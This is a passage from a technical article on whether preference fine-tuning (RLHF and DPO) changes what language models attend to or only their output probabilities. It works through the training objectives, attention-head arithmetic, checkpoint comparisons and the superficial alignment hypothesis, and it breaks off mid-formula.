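# Does preference fine-tuning change what language models attend to, or only what they output?

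## What preference fine-tuning is, and what it could change inside a model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers gather judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model's weights to make responses like the better one more probable. The two standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), and most chat assistants were trained with one of them or a close variant.

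Preference fine-tuning clearly changes what models write, but its effect on how they produce that text is harder to establish. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from the context, which is all the text before it, and from what its weights retain from training. Preference fine-tuning might change how the model uses the context, so that the answer depends on different tokens or more heavily on the same ones. Or it might leave the model's use of context mostly unchanged and shift the probabilities of answers the model could already give.

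In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested models on passages that contradict well-known facts. In one passage, Bobby Moore, the English footballer, is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen. A model that follows the passage answers Komšić, while one that relies on its parametric knowledge, meaning facts it can state from its weights without reading them in the prompt, answers Charles III. Bi and colleagues paired answers of these two kinds, labelled the one that follows the passage as better, and ran DPO on several chat models. On questions like the Moore one, where the passage falsifies every fact in a chain, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-instruct gave the passage's answer 10.0% of the time before this training and 54.9% after it. On simpler questions with a single false fact, its rate rose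 from 24.0% to 74.3%, and that of Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 61.5% to 92.3%.

The trained model may take in more from the word "Komšić", or both names may already have been competing in its last layers and training shifted the balance toward "Komšić". To look for the mechanism, Bi and colleagues took a related set of questions and picked out the first token where the two answers differ. After training, the average score of the passage's token was 16.8 to 21.0 points higher, depending on the model. Either change would produce that increase, so it doesn't show which one made "Komšić" more probable.

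### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses. Preference fine-tuning usually starts from the SFT model.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent pipeline of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI, including the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days: about 47 for pretraining and its extensions, on more than 5 trillion tokens, and about 9 for everything afterwards. The pipeline also has a stage after DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes largely from checking whether an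 answer is correct. A finished chat model may therefore reflect three kinds of fine-tuning, only one of which uses preferences.

The RLHF recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They built it from OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT. The contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO raised the probability of high-scoring responses. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3,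 which has over 100 times as many parameters.

Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model is only a stand-in for people, reliable on text like the text it learned from. RLHF therefore charges the language model for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, which is normally the SFT model. The quantity to maximise is

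$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the responses the model in training generates. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

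Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact optimum, a reweighted version of the reference model, and from that formula one can work backwards and write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that needs nothing except the two models and a collection of preference pairs:

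$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over those pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response in a pair, and $y_l$ is the other one. $\Delta_w$ is the change in the log-probability of $y_w$ from its value under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for $y_l$. When training begins, the model is identical to the reference model, so both differences are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the Komšić answer by 2 and lowered that of the Charles III answer by 3, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss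 has fallen to about 0.47. Each training step raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and it has the largest effect on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

RLHF and DPO differ in practice. For instance, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that RLHF keeps generating new responses during training, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed collection. But both methods score complete responses, and both penalties compare output probabilities, so neither objective has a term for attention or any other internal quantity. The optimiser can lower the DPO loss by changing any weight that affects those probabilities. Attending more to the passage would lower it, and so would weakening the recall of Charles III. The formula doesn't determine which changes occur, so finding out requires examining trained models.

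### How an attention head moves information

Current language models are transformers, networks that keep a running vector at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The final sum at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Some layers are small feed-forward networks (MLPs), which process each position separately. Others are attention layers, which carry information from one position to another and consist of many heads that run in parallel.

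When the model is about to name the head of state, an attention head multiplies the residual stream at that position by a matrix to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream at every position so far by a second matrix to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well they match, and the softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much the head reads from each position.

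What it passes on depends on two further matrices. One turns the residual stream at each position into a value vector. The head adds the value vectors up, each multiplied by its attention weight, and the output matrix converts the total into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the current position. With $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $x_j$ for the residual stream at $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ for the value and output matrices, the head writes

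$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j .$$

Queries and keys affect this sum only through $A_{ij}$. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separate from what information it takes from them and how it writes that information.

A large attention weight need not mean a large contribution. Suppose a head gives attention 0.5 to the first token of the prompt and 0.1 to "Komšić", and their value vectors, after multiplication by the output matrix, have sizes 0.1 and 2. The first token contributes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and the name contributes $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The name contributes four times as much as the first token, even though it gets only a fifth of the attention.

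If fine-tuning doubles the size of the name's vector, the name's contribution rises to 0.4 while the attention pattern stays the same. If fine-tuning instead moves 0.2 of the attention from the first token to a comma whose vector is just as small, the pattern looks clearly different, but the head's output changes by at most 0.04. A change in the attention pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a substantial change in information flow (which tokens and components causally affect the output, and by what route).

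This happens in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the product of weight and vector size in the model. Previous work had found that BERT's heads give a lot of attention to the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker contributes little, because the heads that attend to it most tend to give it the smallest vectors. The rank correlation between weight and size was −0.69 for the marker and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. In the head where vector sizes varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

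Models that generate text do something similar with the first token of the prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token draws very large attention weights although its value vectors are unusually small. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that this is useful because attention to the first token keeps a head from mixing the other tokens together too much. Researchers have long disputed how far attention weights explain outputs, and the arithmetic above is one reason.

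The size of a head's vector is also an incomplete measure of its effect on the answer, because vectors from different heads can cancel and a large vector may push towards the wrong name. Information can also reach the final position indirectly. A head there may attend to the question mark, for example, because earlier layers have already copied information about Moore from the passage to the question mark's position. The head's attention to the passage would then understate how much the answer depends on the passage.

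### Four things that "changed inside" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model has changed inside if its weights have changed. Any training run that has an effect does this, though it may change only a minority of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO left about 76% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and about 88% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Nearly 2 billion weights still changed in the smaller model, and that count doesn't show what those weights do. An attention head whose own weights are unchanged can also attend differently if changes in an earlier layer alter the residual stream it receives.

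Someone else may mean that the attention patterns changed. To check, one runs the models from before and after training on the same text and compares their attention weights head by head. These weights may change without affecting the answer, as the comma example shows.

A stronger claim is that fine-tuning changed how the output causally depends on tokens or components. Establishing this requires intervening in both models, for example by changing the name in the passage or removing a component's output (ablation), and comparing how far the answer shifts. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ablation on Llama-3-8B before and after DPO, with 300 questions from the benchmark that contains the Bobby Moore example. They removed the output of each of the 32 attention layers in turn and measured how this affected the model's tendency to favour the passage's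 answer. The average effect changed sign after DPO in 8 layers, while 11 layers still worked against the passage's answer on average. The causal roles of some layers therefore changed in this case, but because the measurement covers whole layers, it cannot show whether a layer reads different tokens or writes something different about the same ones.

The last and more modest claim is that fine-tuning changed only the output probabilities. People who say this usually mean that the same information arrives by the same routes and the model weighs the candidate answers differently at the end. The claim can't be literally true, because different probabilities require different numbers somewhere earlier in the computation. Even the usual meaning is hard to distinguish in practice from a change in how the model reads the context. If the passage adds 3 points to the score of "Komšić" and memory adds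 4 to the score of "Charles III", the model answers "Charles III". If fine-tuning then cuts memory's contribution to 2, the passage still adds 3, but the answer becomes "Komšić". Editing the name in the passage will now change the answer to match, which it would not have done before. Context reliance, meaning how much the answer changes when the supplied context changes, has increased even though the model reads the context the same way. A test that records only the winning answer would miss that the passage's contribution stayed the same, while a test that records both candidates' scores might detect it.

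Any weight update changes some activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output, so the useful question is which change explains the new behaviour. A good test is to copy internal changes from the tuned model into the untuned one. If copying one change reproduces the new behaviour and copying others does not, that change is a serious candidate. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this test between successive checkpoints of the same models, which had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. From the middle layers onwards, copying the internal states at the positions after the text transferred the change in answers, while copying the states at the text itself did not. However, the training stage behind that change was mostly supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than preference fine-tuning.

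### The stage confound

Many comparisons are between a base model and an instruct model, a released chat model that has usually been through both SFT and preference fine-tuning. Any difference between the two models could come from either stage. The stage confound is crediting preference fine-tuning with a difference that SFT may have caused.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Rewired or Gated?* that could easily lead to this mistake. They gave three small base models and their instruct versions prompts containing a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models followed the falsehood in 65% to 87% of cases, and the instruct models in only 22% to 37%. (When a longer, more plausible passage carried the same falsehood, nearly all the models followed it nearly all the time.) The drop is large and in the opposite direction to the change Bi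 and colleagues produced, where training made models follow false passages more. The comparison can't show that ordinary preference data make models more sceptical, because it includes no checkpoint between the two training stages.

Where such checkpoints exist, SFT often accounts for most of the change. Laubrock scored the authorship judgements by sensitivity, where zero is chance and a negative score means the model ranks human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On textbook summaries, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 scored −0.12 as a base model, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after preference fine-tuning and −0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Apertus, another open model, fell from +0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and then stayed near zero. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would see the decline but might well attribute it to the wrong stage.

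A separate study of OLMo 2, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), found the same pattern on a test of recalling information from the prompt. Failures per 400 trials fell from 194 in the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model. On short chat messages, however, Laubrock found that OLMo 3 Instruct barely moved at SFT (to −0.09) and dropped at DPO (to −0.30).

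The cleanest comparison is therefore between an SFT checkpoint and that same checkpoint after preference fine-tuning. This is now practical because enough developers publish both. *Coopshift* (2026) assembles seven model families that each have a base, an SFT and a preference- or reward-trained release, including OLMo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr and InternLM2. Model names can be misleading, however, so one has to check which checkpoint each model was trained from. The family tree in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) shows that the SFT stage of OLMo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think, the reasoning model. The fall Laubrock measured on newspaper articles, from +0.60 in the OLMo 3 base model to −0.28 in the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint, thus spans two rounds of SFT. After the first round, the score was +0.08.

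Even a matched pair of checkpoints can't show whether a model changed because of the new objective or just from seeing more answers of a certain type, since preference fine-tuning introduces both. Separating the two requires a control run that starts from the same checkpoint and does plain SFT on only the preferred responses. In Bi and colleagues' control run, Qwen2-7B-instruct went from 10.0% to 11.5% on the multi-fact questions, compared with 54.9% after DPO. This suggests that the contrast between better and worse answers caused the improvement, although it is odd that training directly on the desired answers had so little effect, and a longer or stronger SFT run might have narrowed the gap. They also started from finished chat models, so the experiment measures what targeted DPO adds after earlier fine-tuning, not what a first round of general preference data does to an SFT model.

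## What the training objective prescribes, and how the outputs differ

RLHF and DPO share an objective with an exact solution, a formula for the response probabilities of an ideally trained model. We can use this formula to work out when the objective favours a change in how much the model relies on context. Trained networks only approximate the ideal, so predictions from the formula need to be checked against the outputs of real models before and after tuning.

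### The ideal model is a reweighted reference model

For a single prompt $x$, the KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the responses that the model $\pi$ generates. The objective for that prompt is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] \;=\; -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\Big].$$

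The right-hand side moves the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that $r$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$. Its denominator is positive for every response, but the values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, turns them into a probability distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

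Only the first term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from this result. The ideal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then rescaled so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference model. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the exponentials and $Z(x)$ by the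 same factor.

The formula excludes very little, so it gives only weak support to the view that preference fine-tuning merely reweights answers the model could already give. The softmax at a language model's output gives every token a positive probability, so the reference model gives some probability to every response, including those it would never produce in practice. Any other language model with the same vocabulary is therefore a reweighting of the reference model, for some choice of reward. A response that starts out a thousand times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by $\beta \ln 1000$, which is only about 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

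Reweighting may not be a simple operation for the network, either. The reward applies to whole responses, but the model generates them one token at a time. Let $V(s)$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's completions of the partial response $s$. The ideal model's probability for the next token $t$ is then the reference model's probability multiplied by $V(s{+}t)/V(s)$. To give the first token the right probability, the model has to estimate how well responses that begin with that token would answer the prompt. Making that estimate may require processing the prompt differently from the reference model.

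### When the context's effect changes

Take two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. When one divides the ideal probability of A by that of B, $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A against B. Training adds the reward gap, divided by $\beta$, to the reference model's log-odds. Now let $x_1$ be a question with a supporting passage and $x_0$ the same question without it. The passage's effect is the log-odds for $x_1$ minus the log-odds for $x_0$. Writing $g(x)$ for the reward gap $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, training changes that effect by

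$$\frac{g(x_1) - g(x_0)}{\beta}.$$

The context's effect on the log-odds changes only if the reward gap between the two responses differs between the two contexts.

Suppose A and B are the only plausible answers, and the reference model gives A probability 0.8 with the passage and 0.5 without it. The log-odds of A over B are then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ with the passage and 0 without it. One kind of training adds 2 to these log-odds regardless of the passage, perhaps because people like A's tone. Another adds 2 with the passage and subtracts 1 without it, perhaps because A is a good answer only when the passage supports it.

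| Model | A with passage | A without passage | Passage's effect in probability | Passage's effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Bonus of 2 in both contexts | 0.967 | 0.881 | 0.09 | 1.39 |
| Bonus of 2 with, −1 without | 0.967 | 0.269 | 0.70 | 4.39 |

In the second row, the passage still multiplies the odds of A by four, as it did before. It changes the probability less because A is already close to certain without it, so someone who looked only at probabilities would wrongly conclude that the model had mostly stopped using the passage. A test that always supplies the passage can't distinguish the two trained models, since both give A a probability of 0.967.

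Whether real training resembles the second row or the third depends on the reward. People's preferences depend on the question, but reward models capture this imperfectly. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well they do so with a benchmark that pairs each of several responses with its own prompt. In one example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a prompt asking for precise law, and a chatty explanation suits one about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model must score a different response highest when the prompt changes. Three models from the Skywork family averaged between 65% and 70% on the benchmark.

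In mathematics, removing the prompt can make surprisingly little difference to how well a reward model selects solutions. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, scored worked solutions with and without the question. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question included, and to 66.1% with it deleted. The question may have added little because a written solution usually reveals much of the problem. Changing the numbers in the question or substituting a different question disturbed the scores more than deleting it did, so these models do respond to a mismatch between question and solution. The rankings are better evidence of this than the scores, because a drop shared by every solution would cancel out of the reward gap. Substituting a different question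 noticeably disturbed the rankings too. These models were trained to predict correctness, and a reward model trained on human preferences may behave differently.

### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

In the derivation, the probabilities for each prompt can be adjusted freely. But a network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompt-response pairs, and every prompt shares the same weights. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then produces the closest fit the network can express, which depends on how often each comparison appears in the data.

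Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. The model's probabilities for the responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. If most of the preference pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to favour the first, which lowers the probability of the second, the best of the three. At $\theta = 0.5$, the best response's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19, and the average reward from 2 to 1.88. This happens even with unlimited preference data generated from the true rewards, so noisy labels aren't the cause. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way, so two methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce different models.

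The same sharing of weights can make the log-odds criterion harder to interpret. If every preference pair in a dataset includes a passage, the data don't determine the reward gap for prompts without one, and the bonus may or may not carry over to those prompts. A measured change in the passage's effect then depends partly on how the network generalises.

The outcome of training also depends on which responses are sampled for comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO. Like DPO's, the method's ideal model reweights the reference model, but each response's bonus depends on its average chance of being preferred to the sampled responses. A developer could therefore make the bonus depend on the context, even where people's preferences don't, by sampling from one model for prompts with documents and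 from another for prompts without. Chen and colleagues also prove that repeated rounds of training, in which the latest model supplies the new responses and serves as the new reference, can oscillate or collapse onto a few responses.

Even a network that reached the optimum exactly could compute its probabilities in many different ways.

### Comparing outputs token by token

We can measure how tuning changed the outputs directly by checking how probable the tuned model's text is under the base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did this with Meta's Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At every position in each answer, the researchers gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and looked up where the chat model's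 next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

They call a position unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. In their summary of three pairs of models, they give a slightly lower shifted share of 5% to 7%. Most shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while the facts in an answer tended to fall at unshifted positions. Shifts were also largest near the start of the answer.

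The stage confound applies here too, so these figures are weak evidence about preference fine-tuning in particular. Two of the three pairs compare a base model with one that had only been through SFT, and the share of shifted tokens was similarly low in all three.

The method also makes the two models look more alike than they are when each writes on its own. The base model always continues text that the chat model has written, so after "Thank you for asking! The" it is already continuing a chat assistant's answer. On its own, it might have repeated the question or invented another. If the two models agreed on each token independently with probability 0.777, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time. Disagreements are not independent, since they cluster near the start of an answer, but the calculation shows how quickly a small rate of disagreement adds up.

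*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measures how much the few changed tokens matter. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than preferences, applied directly to base models. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the SimpleRL training recipe left the next-token distribution almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions, and the DAPO recipe did so at more than 83%. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce sparse changes.

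The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with the SimpleRL model choosing the next token only where the two models' distributions differed markedly. The SimpleRL model replaced about 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, and accuracy rose from 8% to over 25%, the SimpleRL model's own level. Inserting about 29 of the base model's choices into the SimpleRL model's responses lowered accuracy to the base model's level, though most of those choices looked reasonable to a reader. Where the distributions differed, the SimpleRL model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time, so the training had mostly promoted tokens the base model already ranked highly.

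### How one format crowds out the others

Outsiders rarely know what data a released model was pretrained on, so they can't tell whether tuning taught it a behaviour or made an existing one more common. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Their pretraining data included up to three sets of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, again rewarding correctness rather than preference, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

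The models quickly settled on a single format. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass over the training problems, it wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM format, which was the more accurate of the two. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter models tended to write in ordinary language.

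The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this. With a reward of 1 or 0, it multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the incorrect ones. Zhao and colleagues compared penalties ($\beta$) of 0.001 and 0.01, which give factors of $e^{1000}$ and $e^{100}$. Either factor leaves incorrect answers with almost no probability, but the correct ones keep their proportions to one another. If the reference model's correct solutions to a problem are split evenly between the two formats, the optimal model's are too.

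However, the penalty for dropping a format is tiny. Keeping only a format with a 28% share incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln(1/0.28)$, or about 0.0013 when $\beta$ is 0.001, while the reward for one correct answer is 1. A network that can't solve every problem in every format probably gains more than that by committing to one it handles reliably. This explains why a run can collapse to one format with little penalty, but not why it sometimes commits to the worse one. The higher penalty preserved some solutions in ordinary language, with about the same final accuracy. Since the two settings have practically the same optimum, the difference must come from the course of training.

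Other work also finds that reweighting is an incomplete description. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that a shift of probability alone can't account for the loss of diversity that several studies report after reinforcement learning. Some apparent losses of diversity aren't real, however. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute much of the drop after alignment to the removal of unhelpful responses and to longer answers that combine content the base model would have spread over several responses. Such a combined answer may have been very improbable under the base model, even if the base model already produced each part separately.

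Reinforcement learning also did more than select among formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets of solved problems improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500 test. One pretrained with TinyGSM as its only set of solved problems, which therefore had no other solution format to drop, improved from 4.8% to 9.6%.

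### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Many of these comparisons draw on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after turning a base model into a capable assistant with SFT on only 1,000 examples. Under this hypothesis, "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches the model which format to use with people. Lin and colleagues took their token counts as direct support. They also showed that a prompt with instructions and three worked examples raised the untuned Llama-2-7B from 2.90 to 4.33 on a five-point quality scale, close to the chat version's 4.47.

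The trouble is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed meaning here. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity one can estimate. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with access to the model:

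$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ running with access to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one given a pretrained model. The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of extra weights, so evidence from prompting and fine-tuning can be measured on the same scale. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper bound on the shortest length.

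Some of the bounds are very low. On GSM8K, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, took the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on that test. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training reduces the information needed to reach it. Part of that reduction may come from the GSM8K training examples in the post-training data. The comparison covers post-training as a whole and doesn't isolate the preference stage.

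Critics object that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and include the target level $\delta$ in their definition, so a task can be superficial at 70% accuracy but not at 90%. Another objection comes from a 2025 study by Chen, Perin and colleagues, who counted as superficial only what a model can gain by retraining its final layer, which turns the last residual stream into token scores. They found that this wasn't enough for reasoning tasks. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the test on Olmo 3, retraining only the final layer gave neither high accuracy nor short programs. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to the final layer, which is fair under their definition. But the result does count against the most literal version of the reweighting view, in which tuning changes only the last step.

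### Why the size of an output shift doesn't reveal the size of the internal change

A short program can have large internal effects. Lin and colleagues' prompt changes no weights, yet the model has to read the examples and carry information from them to the answer, which it didn't have to do without the prompt. Program length measures how much information someone must add to the model, but not the route that information takes through it.

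Nearly identical outputs can likewise come from different computations. Suppose the passage about Bobby Moore were accurate and agreed with the model's memory that the answer is Charles III. The passage might add 1 point to that name's score and memory 5 before tuning, with the two amounts swapped afterward. The total would still be 6, and the probabilities would stay the same if the rival names' scores did. Lin and colleagues' method would mark the position as unshifted, although the model had gone from relying mostly on memory to relying mostly on the passage. The output would reveal the difference only if someone changed the passage. Such cases are common in ordinary questions, because the information a user supplies usually agrees with what the model learned in pretraining.

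Conversely, a small internal change can change the text substantially. If the base model gives one word a probability of 0.51 and its rival 0.49, a bonus of 0.1 log-odds units for the rival reverses their order. A model that always picks the likeliest token then writes the rival instead, and everything it writes afterward depends on that word. The AIME experiment shows how much a few such choices can matter.

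Outputs can even change without any change to the network's weights. One can draw many responses from the reference model and pick one with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches $\pi^*$, the distribution of an ideally tuned model. A reward that strongly favors some responses can change the outputs greatly, while every attention pattern and activation on a given text stays the same.

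## Comparisons of attention patterns before and after tuning

The simplest way to look for a change in attention is to run the checkpoints from before and after tuning on the same text and compare their attention weights. The weights are easy to extract, but differences between them are harder to interpret, because a head can give a token a large weight even when that token adds almost nothing to the head's output.

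### How far attention weights explain an output

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarizes the early results. Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of a token's importance, such as gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector. They also found that they could often change the weights without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that the size of a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

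Altered attention weights can give the same output, but this shows only that the output didn't depend on one exact set of weights. The model might still have answered differently if it had attended to nothing in the passage.

Some of the unreliability comes from treating every head alike, as averaging the weights over all heads does. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to the three field-goal distances in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words. The token with the highest average score over all heads seems arbitrary.

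They therefore give each head its own coefficient. The score of a piece of context $s$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s),$$

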